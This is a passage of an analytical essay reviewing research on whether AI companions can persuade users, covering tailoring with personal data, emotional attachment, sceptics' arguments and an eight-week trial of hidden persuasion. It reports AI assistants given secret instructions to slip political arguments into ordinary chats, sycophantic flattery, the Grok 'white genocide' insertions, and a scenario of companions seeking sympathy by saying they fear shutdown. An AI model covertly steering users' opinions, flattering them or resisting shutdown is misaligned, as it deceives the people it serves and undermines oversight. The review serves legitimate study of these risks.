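Participants in all the large experiments talked to a stranger. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the AI's advantage over human strangers may not extend to people the audience already knows and trusts. An AI companion is also familiar to its user, so the relevant comparison may be between a companion and a friend, which none of these experiments made.

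The researchers also paid participants. Those in the 2025 experiments could have stopped after two exchanges and kept their fee, but they continued for seven on average, so many seem to have found the discussion interesting. Still, they had signed up for a study, whereas someone who opens a companion app after a bad day at work may not want to discuss housing policy. As one expert told Science Media Centre Spain, informed consent and a briefing beforehand also set these experiments apart from a real campaign.

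Nearly all the persuasion was overt. The petition experiments came closest to an exception, because the models had instructions not to reveal that they were trying to persuade, but the conversation was still plainly about the petition. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, 2026) instead audited five language models in everyday conversations where people wanted information or advice, and found that the models used persuasive techniques the situation did not necessarily call for. Conversations about mental health contained more appeals to emotion than other conversations. The audit counted techniques and did not measure whether they changed anyone's mind, so it shows only that models use them in the kind of conversation people have with companions.

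The AI beat people at persuasion with long written replies that arrived almost instantly. A talking toy would need two minutes to read one aloud at an ordinary speaking pace of about 150 words a minute. Lita, the research companion, kept its replies to one or two sentences. If the AI's advantage over people depends on fitting many facts into each reply, a companion that talks like a friend should lose most of it.

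A chatbot limited to short messages would not necessarily lose its influence. In the experiment, the AI still moved people by nearly ten points when restricted to about 50 words at a time, roughly as far as coached debating champions did. The result is reassuring only in that a brief chatbot may not be more persuasive than the best humans. One that equals them, costs almost nothing to run and is available to millions of people every night would still have considerable influence.

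There is little evidence on how persuasive AI is in spoken conversation, and the results are mixed. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that in OpenAI's tests of its own voice model, spoken conversations with the AI had 65% of the effect of conversations with humans, and the AI's effect was close to zero a week later. That model is now old. Moore and colleagues found that the newer GPT-5 could persuade people aloud, but only 24 people took part in that test, and they could also read a transcript on the screen.

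*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a companion's way of talking. In it, 616 people in the UK either recorded their views on feminism or discussed it aloud for about ten minutes with GPT-4o, whose replies were limited to 125 tokens, or roughly 90 words. The researchers told some versions of the model to maintain that feminism had gone too far and others that it had not gone far enough, but told none of them to persuade. Opinions moved towards the model's position in both cases, and further when it argued for feminism. They also moved towards feminism when the model had no assigned position. A companion could therefore shift its users' views through leanings it picked up in training, even if its operator did not intend it to.

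Frantzi and colleagues also looked at sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. It affected how people experienced the conversation but had no link with how far their opinions moved. This suggests only tentatively that arguments persuade and a pleasant manner does not, because GPT-4o was sycophantic in nearly every conversation, which left few others for comparison. People also had no earlier relationship with the model and talked to it for only ten minutes, so its warmth had little time to affect them.

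The idea that AI persuades through the number of facts it presents therefore applies only partly to companions. It gives little reason to expect a toy or a chatty companion to outdo a skilled human in one short conversation about politics. It is much less reassuring about actions, because facts were the least effective approach in the petition experiments, and plans and small commitments worked better. A companion can easily encourage both in a brief, warm conversation. Facts could also accumulate. At 12 claims a conversation, a companion would reach 37 within four evenings, although claims spread over a week may not have the same combined effect as claims made within 15 minutes.

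## Whether personal data and an emotional bond add persuasive power

The chatbots in those experiments had no history with the people they persuaded. A companion may have months of notes about its user, and the user may be fond of it. If neither makes its arguments more convincing, a companion is only as persuasive as any other chatbot built on the same model, though it has many more chances to persuade its user.

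### How personal data becomes a tailored argument

Ruth, an invented user, works early shifts at a hospital and talks to her AI companion most evenings. The company that runs it wants users to support a charge for driving into the city centre. One night Ruth mentions that her son's asthma has flared up and that she is dreading the bill for her car.

After Ruth logs off, the software uses a language model to pick out facts worth keeping: she has a son with asthma, drives to work and worries about money. The model then combines them into a summary short enough to reuse. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-day trial at Google DeepMind, an AI laboratory, in which a model rewrote a summary of each participant in one group at the end of every day. For another group, the model built each profile from a questionnaire, turning a score of four out of five into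 a phrase such as "often stays on task".

The next evening, the software places Ruth's summary in the system prompt beside the instruction to promote the charge. The model can now write about cleaner air for children instead of faster buses. A company could also use personal data in training. Hackenburg and colleagues trained models on conversations paired with details about the participants. They also gave such details to the scoring model that chose between draft replies.

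Every step can go wrong. The boy with asthma might be Ruth's nephew, not her son. The summary might leave out that the doctor blames damp in the flat, which would make an argument about exhaust fumes sound ignorant. The software might retrieve only the note about the car, and the model might then mention the cost of the charge before Ruth has thought of it. If the companion does bring up her son, she may wonder why it is using him to sell a traffic policy. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) draws on users' accounts of companions that brought up their past when they did not want them to.

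Even if every step works, the gain may be small. Any competent chatbot would mention clean air, and Ruth might well tell it about her son as soon as it asked what she thought.

A chatbot can also tailor its arguments to how someone is reacting in the moment. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), Wei, Qu and colleagues gave a chatbot readings of people's heart rate and pupil size from a virtual-reality headset while it argued against their opinions. Each of the 24 participants had two conversations with the readings and two without. People moved towards the chatbot's position in 53% of the conversations with readings and 26% of those without.

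That is a large difference from a tiny study, and the readings may not have caused it. Only the version with readings had instructions to guess the person's state and choose a suitable tone. It also asked fewer questions, so a more assertive style could explain the result.

### What happens when researchers add personal data

Some of the best-known evidence for tailoring comes from a study that used very little personal data. Matz and colleagues (2024), in *The Potential of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion at Scale*, had ChatGPT write marketing, political and health messages to suit a reader's personality or political ideology, using only a short prompt that named the trait. According to Akbulut and colleagues' summary, the tailored messages had significantly more influence than untailored ones, both on how persuasive people found them and on outcomes such as willingness to pay or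 donate. Finding a message persuasive is weaker evidence of influence than paying, because people can admire an argument without changing their minds.

*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025) reports on online debates in which people faced either another human or GPT-4. In some debates, GPT-4 received basic details about its opponent, such as age, gender, education and political affiliation. The odds that someone ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2% higher against GPT-4 with these details than against a human. The increase in probability is smaller. If the chance were 50% against a human, it would be 64% against GPT-4 with these details.

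*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites the 81.2% as the gain over a persuader without personal data, but the comparison was with human debaters. GPT-4 without personal data was not reliably more persuasive than the humans, which suggests that the data helped, but this evidence is indirect. One comparison can reach statistical significance and the other just miss it even when the two versions of GPT-4 barely differ.

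Hackenburg and colleagues ran much larger experiments that directly compared chatbots with and without personal data. They estimated that personal data increased persuasion by 0.43 points, with a plausible range of 0.22 to 0.64. In the simplest version, the model's prompt included the person's starting opinion and their written explanation of it. The versions that involved training also used nine facts about each person's background and politics. No method of personalizing added as much as one point in any experiment.

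In one experiment, tailoring made an assistant less persuasive. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) gave 407 people in the UK a fictional decision about a city's flood barriers. They read an expert assessment recommending that the city set money aside for risks, said whether they approved the budget, and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. Then they talked to an assistant that argued against the experts. It used the same arguments with everyone, but it was plain with some people and friendly with others, and it explained things in terms of the person's job, studies or hobbies for only some of them.

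The plain, untailored assistant reduced confidence in the experts the most. Tailoring alone made it about 7 points less effective, and so did friendliness alone. An assistant with both was only 3.6 points less effective than the plain one, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers suggest that a personal reference fits a friendly manner but seems out of place with a neutral one. But the assistant's style had no detectable effect on decisions. Between 54% and 60% of those who had approved the budget rejected it after the conversation.

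The tailoring in this experiment was clumsy. The assistant announced that it would use the person's background to explain its answer, and it tried to be friendly with emojis and praise such as "Great question". More importantly, it could not choose a different argument for each person. In Ruth's case, this would be like repeating the argument about buses with an analogy from hospital work. The experiment is good evidence that superficial personalization can backfire, but it provides little evidence about a companion that picks the reason its user cares about most.

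### Why the results conflict

The findings conflict partly because researchers made different comparisons. Yazan and colleagues describe a series of political experiments by Lin and colleagues in which personalisation at first looked like the most effective strategy. A later experiment added a control group whose chatbot did not personalise its answers, and the advantage was no longer statistically significant. Yazan and colleagues also point to work in which every persuasive conversation was personalised, so it could not show whether personalisation caused the effect. In some earlier studies, researchers may have credited personal data with persuasion that a good chatbot would have achieved without it.

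Another likely reason is the difference between a message and a conversation. People can't raise objections while reading an advert, so a writer who already knows the reader has an advantage. In a conversation, people explain their objections, so even an untailored chatbot can make its replies personal after a message or two. This would explain why Matz and colleagues found a benefit in written messages while Hackenburg and colleagues found so little in conversations. It is a guess, though, because the two teams also used different data and measured different outcomes.

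Tailoring may also take up space that could have gone to evidence. In the flood experiment, personal explanations made answers about 21 words longer without adding anything about the budget. When the researchers adjusted for length and readability, the separate effects of tailoring and friendliness were no longer statistically significant. But both features changed the length and readability of the answers, so the adjustment cannot separate the effects of the features themselves from those of length and readability.

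Some researchers think the experiments used the wrong data. Yazan and colleagues cite Teeny and Matz, who argue that facts about people help persuade them only if they care about those facts. For example, an analogy from the ward will not persuade a nurse who does not see nursing as part of who she is. On this view, moral values or personality would work better than age or occupation, and a companion could learn them over months of conversation. Yazan and colleagues also mention a study in which explanations that matched people's own criteria for a decision made them more likely to take an AI's advice in two of three tasks.

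This is the best reason to think that companions could gain more from personal data than the experiments suggest. But Hackenburg and colleagues' models already had each person's own account of why they held their opinion, which is highly relevant. Months of notes about Ruth's sleep and her sister would probably add little to that in an argument about traffic. *Ψ-Bench* (2026), a test of persuasive dialogue, reports much stronger results when models can read a client's full profile. But a language model scores those dialogues, so the test measures whether a model rates the tailoring as persuasive. The experiments on humans are better evidence, and they suggest that personal data adds little to a political argument.

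Persuading people to act may be different, since the extra signatures in the petition experiments came mainly from existing supporters. A companion's notes could show that Ruth already supports clean-air campaigns, has Thursday off, and tends to say yes when she is in a good mood. None of these experiments tested using personal data to decide whom to ask and when.

### How attachment forms

Researchers can produce some attachment to a chatbot within weeks. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues identified a pattern in a model's internal activity that corresponded to relationship-seeking behaviour, such as joking, expressing emotion and claiming to have had experiences. They strengthened or weakened this behaviour by adding or subtracting the pattern while the model wrote. In their main trial, 2,028 British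 adults talked to one of five versions of the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or British policy, and whether the model could draw on earlier conversations.

People who talked to relationship-seeking versions of the AI felt better understood, by 10 points out of 100, than those who talked to versions that avoided a relationship. They were also 6 points sadder when conversations ended. Their reliance on the AI, which included acting on its advice, was only 2.7 points higher. Talking about personal matters rather than policy raised reliance more, by 8.6 points.

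People became most attached to a moderately relationship-seeking version, and the strongest version put some people off. At first, people found a relationship-seeking model 11 points more engaging than one that kept its distance, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Meanwhile, their sadness at the end of conversations grew. Users' attachment to a companion may therefore outlast its appeal, although nobody knows which of the two matters more for persuasion.

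Memory had no detectable effect on how likeable or engaging people found the model, and it moved their view of the model only 3 points towards "friend". People did notice when the model remembered them, rating its memory at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 for the version without one. Memory may have added little because warmth already makes people feel known. Even without memory, relationship-seeking models seemed 13 points more personalised than the others.

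The Google DeepMind trial found a similar result for closeness. Its 992 participants spent 15 to 20 minutes a day for five days getting advice about their relationships. One group's chatbot received summaries of earlier sessions, another's received a profile from the questionnaire, and the third's received no personal information. Closeness rose steadily in all three groups, and the five-day averages were almost identical, at 4.18, 4.22 and 4.16. Participants in all three groups also increasingly saw the chatbot as competent and useful.

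Akbulut and colleagues conclude that repeated exposure mattered more than personalisation. The comparison between groups supports the claim about personalisation, since the researchers assigned people to them at random. The evidence for exposure is weaker because everyone in the analysis completed all five sessions, so there was no randomly assigned group with fewer sessions for comparison. People may simply have come to like the task more, or become more generous in their ratings.

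After the first session, both personalised groups were less willing to follow advice than the group without personalisation. The chatbot with a memory had nothing stored on the first day, so its instructions on how to personalise may have put people off. Willingness to follow advice then rose in all three groups.

Memory may also have led people to share more. The number of personal details participants shared rose faster when the chatbot had a memory, but these participants did not report deeper or more intimate conversations than the others. If other studies find the same, people may be telling a companion more without realising it. A bond would then help an operator collect data, even if the data did little to improve the companion's arguments.

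In the companionship study by Hwang and colleagues, people's views of their own companions predicted how they saw the generic chatbot from the start. After four weekly sessions, participants reported about as much attachment to the chatbot as to their own companion, though some of the original 110 had left by then, and those who stayed may have liked it more. Even they scored the chatbot lower than their own companion on a measure that included whether they thought of it as irreplaceable, and told it less intimate things.

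### What a bond changes

Sharing emotions with an AI makes people more willing to do it again. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to one. After a five-minute chat, 70% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI in future, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a person. The effect held even for people who had originally asked for a human.

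The team also ran a 28-day trial with OpenAI in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Among those assigned personal topics, the share who would take a personal issue to an AI rose from 32% to 43%, while the share who would take it to a human fell from 83% to 72%. People could choose both. Neither share changed much among those assigned non-personal topics. These are stated preferences, and Shi and colleagues did not check whom people later confided in. More than half of those who enrolled dropped out or failed to meet the study's requirements, and those people may have been less keen on talking to an AI.

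An emotional bond could increase a companion's influence by changing whom a user confides in first, even if affection does not make any single argument stronger. If Ruth starts taking her worries to the companion before her sister, the companion comments on them first. Her sister may never hear about a decision, and so have no chance to disagree with it. This effect is plausible, but neither of Shi and colleagues' experiments measured it.

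Kirk and colleagues found one change in belief that went beyond the relationship itself. After a month, people who had talked to relationship-seeking models were 5 points more inclined to believe that AI is conscious and has feelings. A single conversation had no detectable effect on that belief a month later. The shift is small, but it bears directly on Barnes's scenario in which companions win public sympathy by saying they fear being shut down. A persona that talked as if it had feelings might gradually persuade some users that it did, without the company having to argue for it.

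Half the participants spent the month discussing British policy, but the published results do not test whether a warmer model was better at changing their opinions, so it is unclear whether the same warmth would change someone's view of a traffic charge. Other experiments suggest that people's feelings about a chatbot can change without a matching change in their decisions. Wei and colleagues describe work on conversations about charitable giving in which changes to a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality affected trust and empathy but did not consistently change donations.

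Some research does hint that an emotional bond could add persuasive power. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) cites earlier research in which small talk and self-disclosure built a rapport that could help with persuasion. *Digital Companionship* (2025) reports that some people used their relationships with chatbots to change behaviour they had struggled to change alone. But these people wanted to change, like the petition supporters who needed a push, so the finding does not show that a companion could talk them into something they opposed.

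Research on human friends shows that social ties can affect behaviour, at least slightly. *A 61-Million-Person Experiment in Social Influence and Political Mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) studied a reminder to vote that Facebook showed its American users on the day of the 2010 congressional elections. Most users saw the reminder with pictures of friends who had said they had voted. Small, randomly chosen groups saw either the reminder without pictures or no reminder. According to public voting records, the version with pictures raised turnout by about 0.4 percentage points, while the reminder alone had no detectable effect.

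The friends' pictures made only a small difference, and the friends were not arguing for anything. They had also voted, as the reminder asked, which an AI companion cannot do. Evidence about friends who try to change each other's opinions has the same problems as evidence about spouses. People choose friends and spouses who already agree with them, and a friend, unlike an AI companion, has something to lose by giving bad advice.

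### The missing experiment

A direct test of the worry would have people's own, established companions try to persuade them, but no published trial of this kind has been found. Even De Freitas and colleagues' experiment on companions that resist goodbyes used a stand-in chatbot, which participants talked to for 15 minutes. *Talk2AI* (2026) had people discuss the same topic with the same model over four weeks, which is useful for studying repeated persuasion, but it assigned the topic, such as climate change or maths anxiety, and did not set out to build a friendship.

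Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, came closest to testing this. Participants used a new assistant for four weeks before some versions of it began slipping in arguments about universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. Those who already used AI could bring a document written by their usual model so the new assistant would know their preferences. Eight weeks of these hidden arguments moved opinions by only 0.034 standard deviations.

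A single conversation openly devoted to the subject moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, but it was with a separate chatbot in the final survey, so the experiment cannot show whether a familiar assistant would have done better. In an earlier test, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with the assistant they had been using for about three weeks. A version told to present social media positively moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations more than a balanced one, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. This shows that a familiar assistant can persuade its users, but not whether familiarity helped, because nobody had the same conversation with an unfamiliar one. It was also a general assistant rather than a companion, and average trust in it had risen only from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5 over the first four weeks.

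A better test would randomly assign people who had used a companion for at least several months to four groups. In the first, each person's own companion would argue for a policy. In the second, an unfamiliar chatbot with access to the companion's notes would make the same case. In the third, an unfamiliar chatbot would make the case without the notes. The fourth group would talk to their own companions about something else. All the chatbots would run on the same model, with the same instructions and the same limit on reply length.

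The researchers would measure the effect of the bond by comparing the companion with the stranger that has notes, and the effect of the data by comparing the two strangers. They would record opinions on a 100-point scale, offer people a real chance to act, and follow up for months. They would also need a version in which the arguments came up during ordinary conversation, because a companion that suddenly made a speech about road pricing might seem to be malfunctioning.

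Such a trial would have to be large to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point advantage for the companion. If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points and people's ratings before and after correlate at 0.8, adjusting for the first rating reduces the standard deviation to 25 × √(1 − 0.8²) = 15 points. Each group then needs about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 15² ÷ 2² ≈ 880 people, or roughly 3,500 in all. Only 139 of the companion users whom Hwang and colleagues surveyed shared records showing more than a month of use. An independent team would probably need help from a companion company, which might not want the results published.

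The ethical problems may be harder to solve. Telling users exactly when their companion will try to persuade them would spoil the test, but not telling them would mean secretly altering something they may depend on. Explaining the deception afterwards might not repair the damage, because a lonely person could then learn that the one confidant they trusted had been following a researcher's script. The notes would also contain information about friends and relatives who had not consented to the study.

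Ethics boards allow some covert persuasion. The boards at Yale and Columbia judged Velez and colleagues' experiment exempt from their full requirements, though its topic was mild and the assistant was not anyone's confidant. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers cannot justify causing participants real harm, so experiments have to use low stakes. A trial of AI companions could follow the same rule by choosing a minor policy, excluding people in crisis and getting participants' consent in advance to hear an argument at an unspecified time. Hwang and colleagues also recommend that study chatbots monitor for signs of harmful reliance, steer people towards stopping if necessary and alert the researchers immediately.

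These precautions would make the trial safer but less informative about the users people worry about most. Someone in the middle of a divorce who talks to a companion for hours every night would probably be excluded, and results from contented users arguing about parking might not apply to that person.

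## The case that the danger is overstated

Sceptics generally accept that chatbots can change minds in an experiment. Felix Simon, who studies AI's effects on society at Oxford, calls that "pretty big news" in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026). But he thinks that persuading people who are already listening is the "easy" part. Getting their attention is difficult, and changing an opinion they already hold is harder still. Most of the experiments skip the problem of getting attention, because researchers pay people to discuss a policy.

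### Why people should be hard to fool

Barnes gave evolution as one of her reasons for doubt, and the sceptics develop the argument further. Ancestors who believed whatever they heard would have been easy to exploit for anyone who wanted their food or their loyalty, so natural selection should have favoured people who checked what they were told, which psychologists call epistemic vigilance. In *Don’t Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) explain that people ask whether a claim fits what they already know, whether good arguments support it, and whether its source is reliable and means well.

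An analysis of more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries found that people are good at telling true news from false. When they got it wrong, they tended to doubt true stories rather than believe false ones. *Sophistry on Steroids?*, a draft paper by the philosopher Robin McKenna, suggests that there may be a limit to how persuadable people are, in which case better technology would not make them much easier to persuade.

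Vigilance did little to protect the people who talked to AI in the contests with human experts, where participants were very poor at noticing false claims. The two findings are compatible because a news story about a miracle cure clashes with things readers already know, but an invented figure about rents in Leeds does not, so it seems plausible at first.

The theory is also less reassuring about companions than about adverts, because people are less guarded with sources they trust. Simon and Altay acknowledge that mass persuasion can work when trust is high, as when people quickly accepted the news that Queen Elizabeth II had died. They doubt that AI has earned that trust yet, since only 27% of people in one survey trusted generative AI for news and information about politics. But trust varies by subject, and someone who would never ask a chatbot about tax policy may still take a companion's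 view of her sister seriously.

### The record of earlier alarms

Early theories of mass communication held that the media could put opinions directly into people's heads. Researchers long ago abandoned them for theories of smaller, less direct effects. In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) see the fears about AI as the latest in a series of panics about new technology. They think these panics arise partly because people often wrongly assume that others are more gullible than themselves.

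In 2016, the consultancy Cambridge Analytica supposedly used personal data to swing the American election and the Brexit referendum. Critics called its claims marketing hype at the time, and later research has largely supported the critics, according to Simon in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*. Predictions that AI would upend the 2024 elections did not come true either.

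Simon and Altay also review the effects of heavy campaign spending on persuasion. The 2024 election cycle in the United States cost more than $15 billion. Yet Kalla and Broockman combined 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising and found an average effect of zero on which candidate people chose in a general election. Their own nine new experiments also averaged zero. Another team showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political adverts each over eight months, with minimal effect. Commercial advertising does only slightly better, with a 1% increase in budget typically raising sales by about 0.1%.

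This is strong evidence about adverts and canvassing, but it may not carry over to long conversations. Even at 30 seconds each, those 754 adverts would total only about six hours, which a keen companion user could exceed in a week. The voters also could not ask the adverts questions.

In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings...*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) guesses that AI's persuasive ability, broadly defined, lies somewhere between that of an ordinary person and that of a typical professional. Lab experiments suggest it is higher, but Linch gives more weight to how little AI persuasion seems to have achieved in the world so far. That is reasonable when judging large public effects. The lack of visible impact is weaker evidence about companions, because their conversations are private and their influence on a user's spending or relationships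 would not show up in election results.

In 2023, Simon, Altay and Mercier left companions out of their argument. In a footnote, they mentioned that chatbots could form relationships with people at scale and then feed them misinformation, but called this possibility "entirely speculative". Two years later, Simon and Altay addressed it. Their best argument is that there is little evidence people change their politics to match a romantic partner's, even though partners spend years together and trust each other deeply. People tend to choose like-minded partners, as Barnes also noted, and although some couples become slightly more alike, having children or buying a home together could explain that as well as persuasion could. Simon and Altay see little reason to expect an AI to have more influence than a human partner. They also think a companion is more likely to adopt its user's opinions than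 to challenge them.

This weakens Barnes's benchmark, in which a companion affects opinions about as much as a charismatic partner would. If partners barely affect each other's votes, a companion could meet the benchmark and still be politically harmless. But couples who agreed from the start had little to persuade each other of, so we can't learn from them what happens when one partner tries to change the other's mind. Politics is also a narrow test of a partner's influence. Most married people would say that their spouse has affected where they live or how they spend their money.

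### Attention, and how rarely politics comes up

A message can persuade only people who see it, and AI can write more messages but cannot give people more time to read them. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs between $48 and $75 with AI, compared with $100 with traditional campaign methods. The saving is limited because the estimate includes the cost of reaching people.

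People open companion apps on their own, often every evening, so the apps' makers have much less trouble getting their attention than a political campaign does. But these users came for companionship and may not want to discuss politics.

The best figures on how often people discuss politics with a chatbot come from Claude, a general assistant. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports on 250,000 conversations from one week in the autumn. About 5.75% of American conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were about elections or voting. In only about one in 10,000 did the user ask for advice on whom or what to vote for. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day, politics came up in about 10% of conversations, and more than 5% were about elections or voting. Most users wanted information, such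 as how to register or where a candidate stood. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* also reports that users preferred information to recommendations.

These figures count conversations, so the behaviour looks rarer than it would in a count of people. Someone who has 500 conversations in a year and asks how to vote in one of them does so in only 0.2% of conversations. This helps explain how 11% of the Americans in the May poll who used AI for social, emotional or personal purposes could have used it to explore how to vote. Anthropic also found that people were much more likely to want help deciding in obscure contests, such as judicial elections and ballot measures. Voters often know little about these, so a chatbot's suggestion could carry more weight than in a presidential race.

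### When persuasion does people good

The persuasive ability that worries people can also correct false beliefs. Linch describes an experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, and the reduction was still there two months later. Velez and colleagues cite an average reduction of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials of this kind. Other studies have used chatbots to ease worries about the HPV vaccine and to reduce prejudice against undocumented immigrants.

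Simon and Altay think these conversations work because the chatbot supplies facts and answers each person's reasons for believing something. In Costello and colleagues' study, the AI reduced belief in false conspiracies but not in true ones, such as the CIA's MKUltra programme. If that pattern holds generally, AI will be most persuasive when it is right, and people will usually come away better informed.

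Another possible explanation for the pattern is that the model argued less well against events that really happened. The political experiments are also less encouraging because, as Simon concedes, some of the most persuasive models were among the least accurate. A model can also mislead without saying anything false, by choosing only the facts that suit its case. Whether people end up better informed therefore depends a great deal on what the operator wants them to believe.

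McKenna nevertheless does not think it irrational to change one's mind because a chatbot has given good reasons. People depend on others for most of what they know, and humans also lie and make mistakes. A well-informed, trustworthy friend would be a better source than a chatbot on the fall of Gaddafi (McKenna's example), but such friends are scarce, and a chatbot would be better than a badly informed friend.

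A related argument is that adults should be free to choose what influences them. They already choose friends, newspapers and churches that shape their opinions, and someone who enjoys talking to an opinionated chatbot may be making a sensible choice. Stopping them would also do some harm, especially to people with few alternatives. The argument is weaker if the influence is hidden, since a user who chose a companion for its sense of humour did not choose to be influenced by its sponsor. Whether such a user has consented is a moral question that researchers cannot answer by measuring changes in opinion.

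### Eight weeks of hidden arguments

Velez and colleagues tested the sceptics' prediction directly by building an assistant that people used for other things and hiding persuasion inside it. They recruited users by emailing nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. The assistant could search the web, talk aloud and run on a phone, and users could choose between DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 as its model. For the first four weeks, the researchers paid people to get used to it by doing tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims.

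They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 of them had an assistant with secret instructions to argue about universal basic income, and 1,106 had an ordinary one. The remaining 632 also had the ordinary assistant, but at the end they had one conversation with a separate chatbot that openly argued against their view of basic income. Everyone was paid for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

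The model had secret instructions to look out for conversations about subjects such as jobs, taxes or poverty. If a natural opening arose, it was to explain basic income and add one or two sentences arguing against it to supporters or for it to opponents. It could do this at most once per conversation. A second model checked whether each mention seemed forced. If a forced mention came in the last paragraph of a reply, the software deleted that paragraph before the user saw it.

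The hidden arguments had an estimated effect of 0.034 standard deviations, with a plausible range from about zero to 0.069, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation. The researchers also treated one question, about a payment of $1,500 a month, as if it were a referendum. The hidden arguments shifted support by an estimated 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance, while the open conversation shifted it by 21 points. Weekly surveys during the eight weeks detected no effect at any point and no sign of one building up.

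### Why the effect was so small

The subject rarely came up. The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to encounter it, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to every user's daily news digest and suggestions for conversations about money and the economy to the home page. Even so, 40% had not encountered the subject by the end. It came up in about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations, or roughly two per person over the eight weeks.

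The assistant would have had even fewer chances to persuade users on most political subjects. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations on the platform and everyday matters of money and work in 4.5%, but immigration came up in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%.

Rarity does not explain the whole result, as a simple calculation shows. The average of 0.034 covers everyone in the stealth group, including people who never heard an argument. Some others heard only a mention that did not clearly take the assigned side. Overall, the secret instructions raised the share of people who heard at least one argument for that side by 51 percentage points. If the instructions affected opinions only through those arguments, the effect on the people they reached was

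0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.067 standard deviations.

The researchers estimate an effect of 0.068 among the people the arguments reached. That is twice the average for the whole group, but only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. So failing to reach people accounts for a factor of about two in the open conversation's tenfold advantage, and the weakness of the arguments that did reach them accounts for a factor of about five.

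One likely reason for this weakness is that the arguments were short. In a typical stealth conversation, the sentences that named basic income came to 54 words, compared with 212 in the open one. Another is that their effect had time to fade. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, whereas someone in the stealth group might have heard the argument weeks before the final survey. About a quarter of the people who took that survey had a conversation with a natural opening for basic income in the 24 hours before it. Among them, the estimated effect on people who heard the argument was 0.14, about two-fifths of the open conversation's effect. The researchers did this analysis after the fact, and people who discussed money that day may differ from everyone else. But if fading explains the weak effect, that matters for companions, because they can bring a subject up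 again the next evening.

More exposure did not produce a larger effect. For a fair comparison, the researchers replayed conversations from the first four weeks under the secret instructions and predicted how often the assistant would find an opening to persuade each person. The third of people with the most predicted openings went on to have an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but the first group's opinions moved no further than the second's.

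This comparison has limits, because the two groups differed by only about one brief conversation in eight weeks. People who often talk about the economy may also have firmer opinions about it. The estimate is also too imprecise to rule out that extra exposure made a difference about as large as the entire average effect. The result doesn't support the idea that the effects of hidden arguments accumulate, but it can't show what would happen after hundreds of them.

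### What users noticed

Even these brief mentions slightly lowered users' opinion of the assistant. People in the stealth group were more likely than those with the ordinary assistant to feel that their assistant was biased and trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Each difference was 0.12 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company trying this would risk losing customers, and that pushing harder would make the persuasion easier to detect.

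The risk of losing customers looks modest. The stealth group trusted the assistant and messaged it about as much as the others did. The number of messages is weak evidence, because the payments gave people a reason to keep talking even if they were annoyed.

Pushing harder would probably have been much more noticeable. People whose chatbot was openly persuasive rated it 1.55 standard deviations higher for trying to persuade them than people whose chatbot talked about autumn, whereas hidden persuasion raised that rating by only 0.13. The researchers also generated openly persuasive replies to messages from users in the hidden-persuasion group. A model that predicts which replies people prefer scored the hidden-persuasion versions higher in 67% of cases. Operators therefore face a trade-off, because users are more likely to recognise and dislike the replies that change minds.

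A clumsy attempt at manipulation can go badly wrong. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. People noticed, and the incident became national news.

### Small effects across many people

Velez and colleagues think even an effect this small could matter in a close election. A company that shifted support for a ballot measure by one percentage point among ten million voters would sway 100,000 people. The experiment neither establishes nor rules out a true effect that large.

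McKenna's main worry is similar, and it doesn't require AI to be more persuasive than humans. Anyone who owns a capable model can produce huge numbers of arguments cheaply, but only a handful of companies can afford to build one. Those companies could therefore come to dominate the "marketplace of arguments", McKenna's term for the stock of reasons people draw on when they discuss an issue. Even if each argument were sound and people were right to find it convincing, the public would still get a lopsided picture because so many of the arguments came from one side.

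Sceptics also argue that people hear opposing views from colleagues, relatives and the news, and that rival companies may lean in different directions. Users can also ask a chatbot for the other side of an argument. A company that tilted its answers on many subjects would give outside auditors more chances to catch it. These protections are weaker for companion users who have few other people to talk to.

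### Which limits a companion would share

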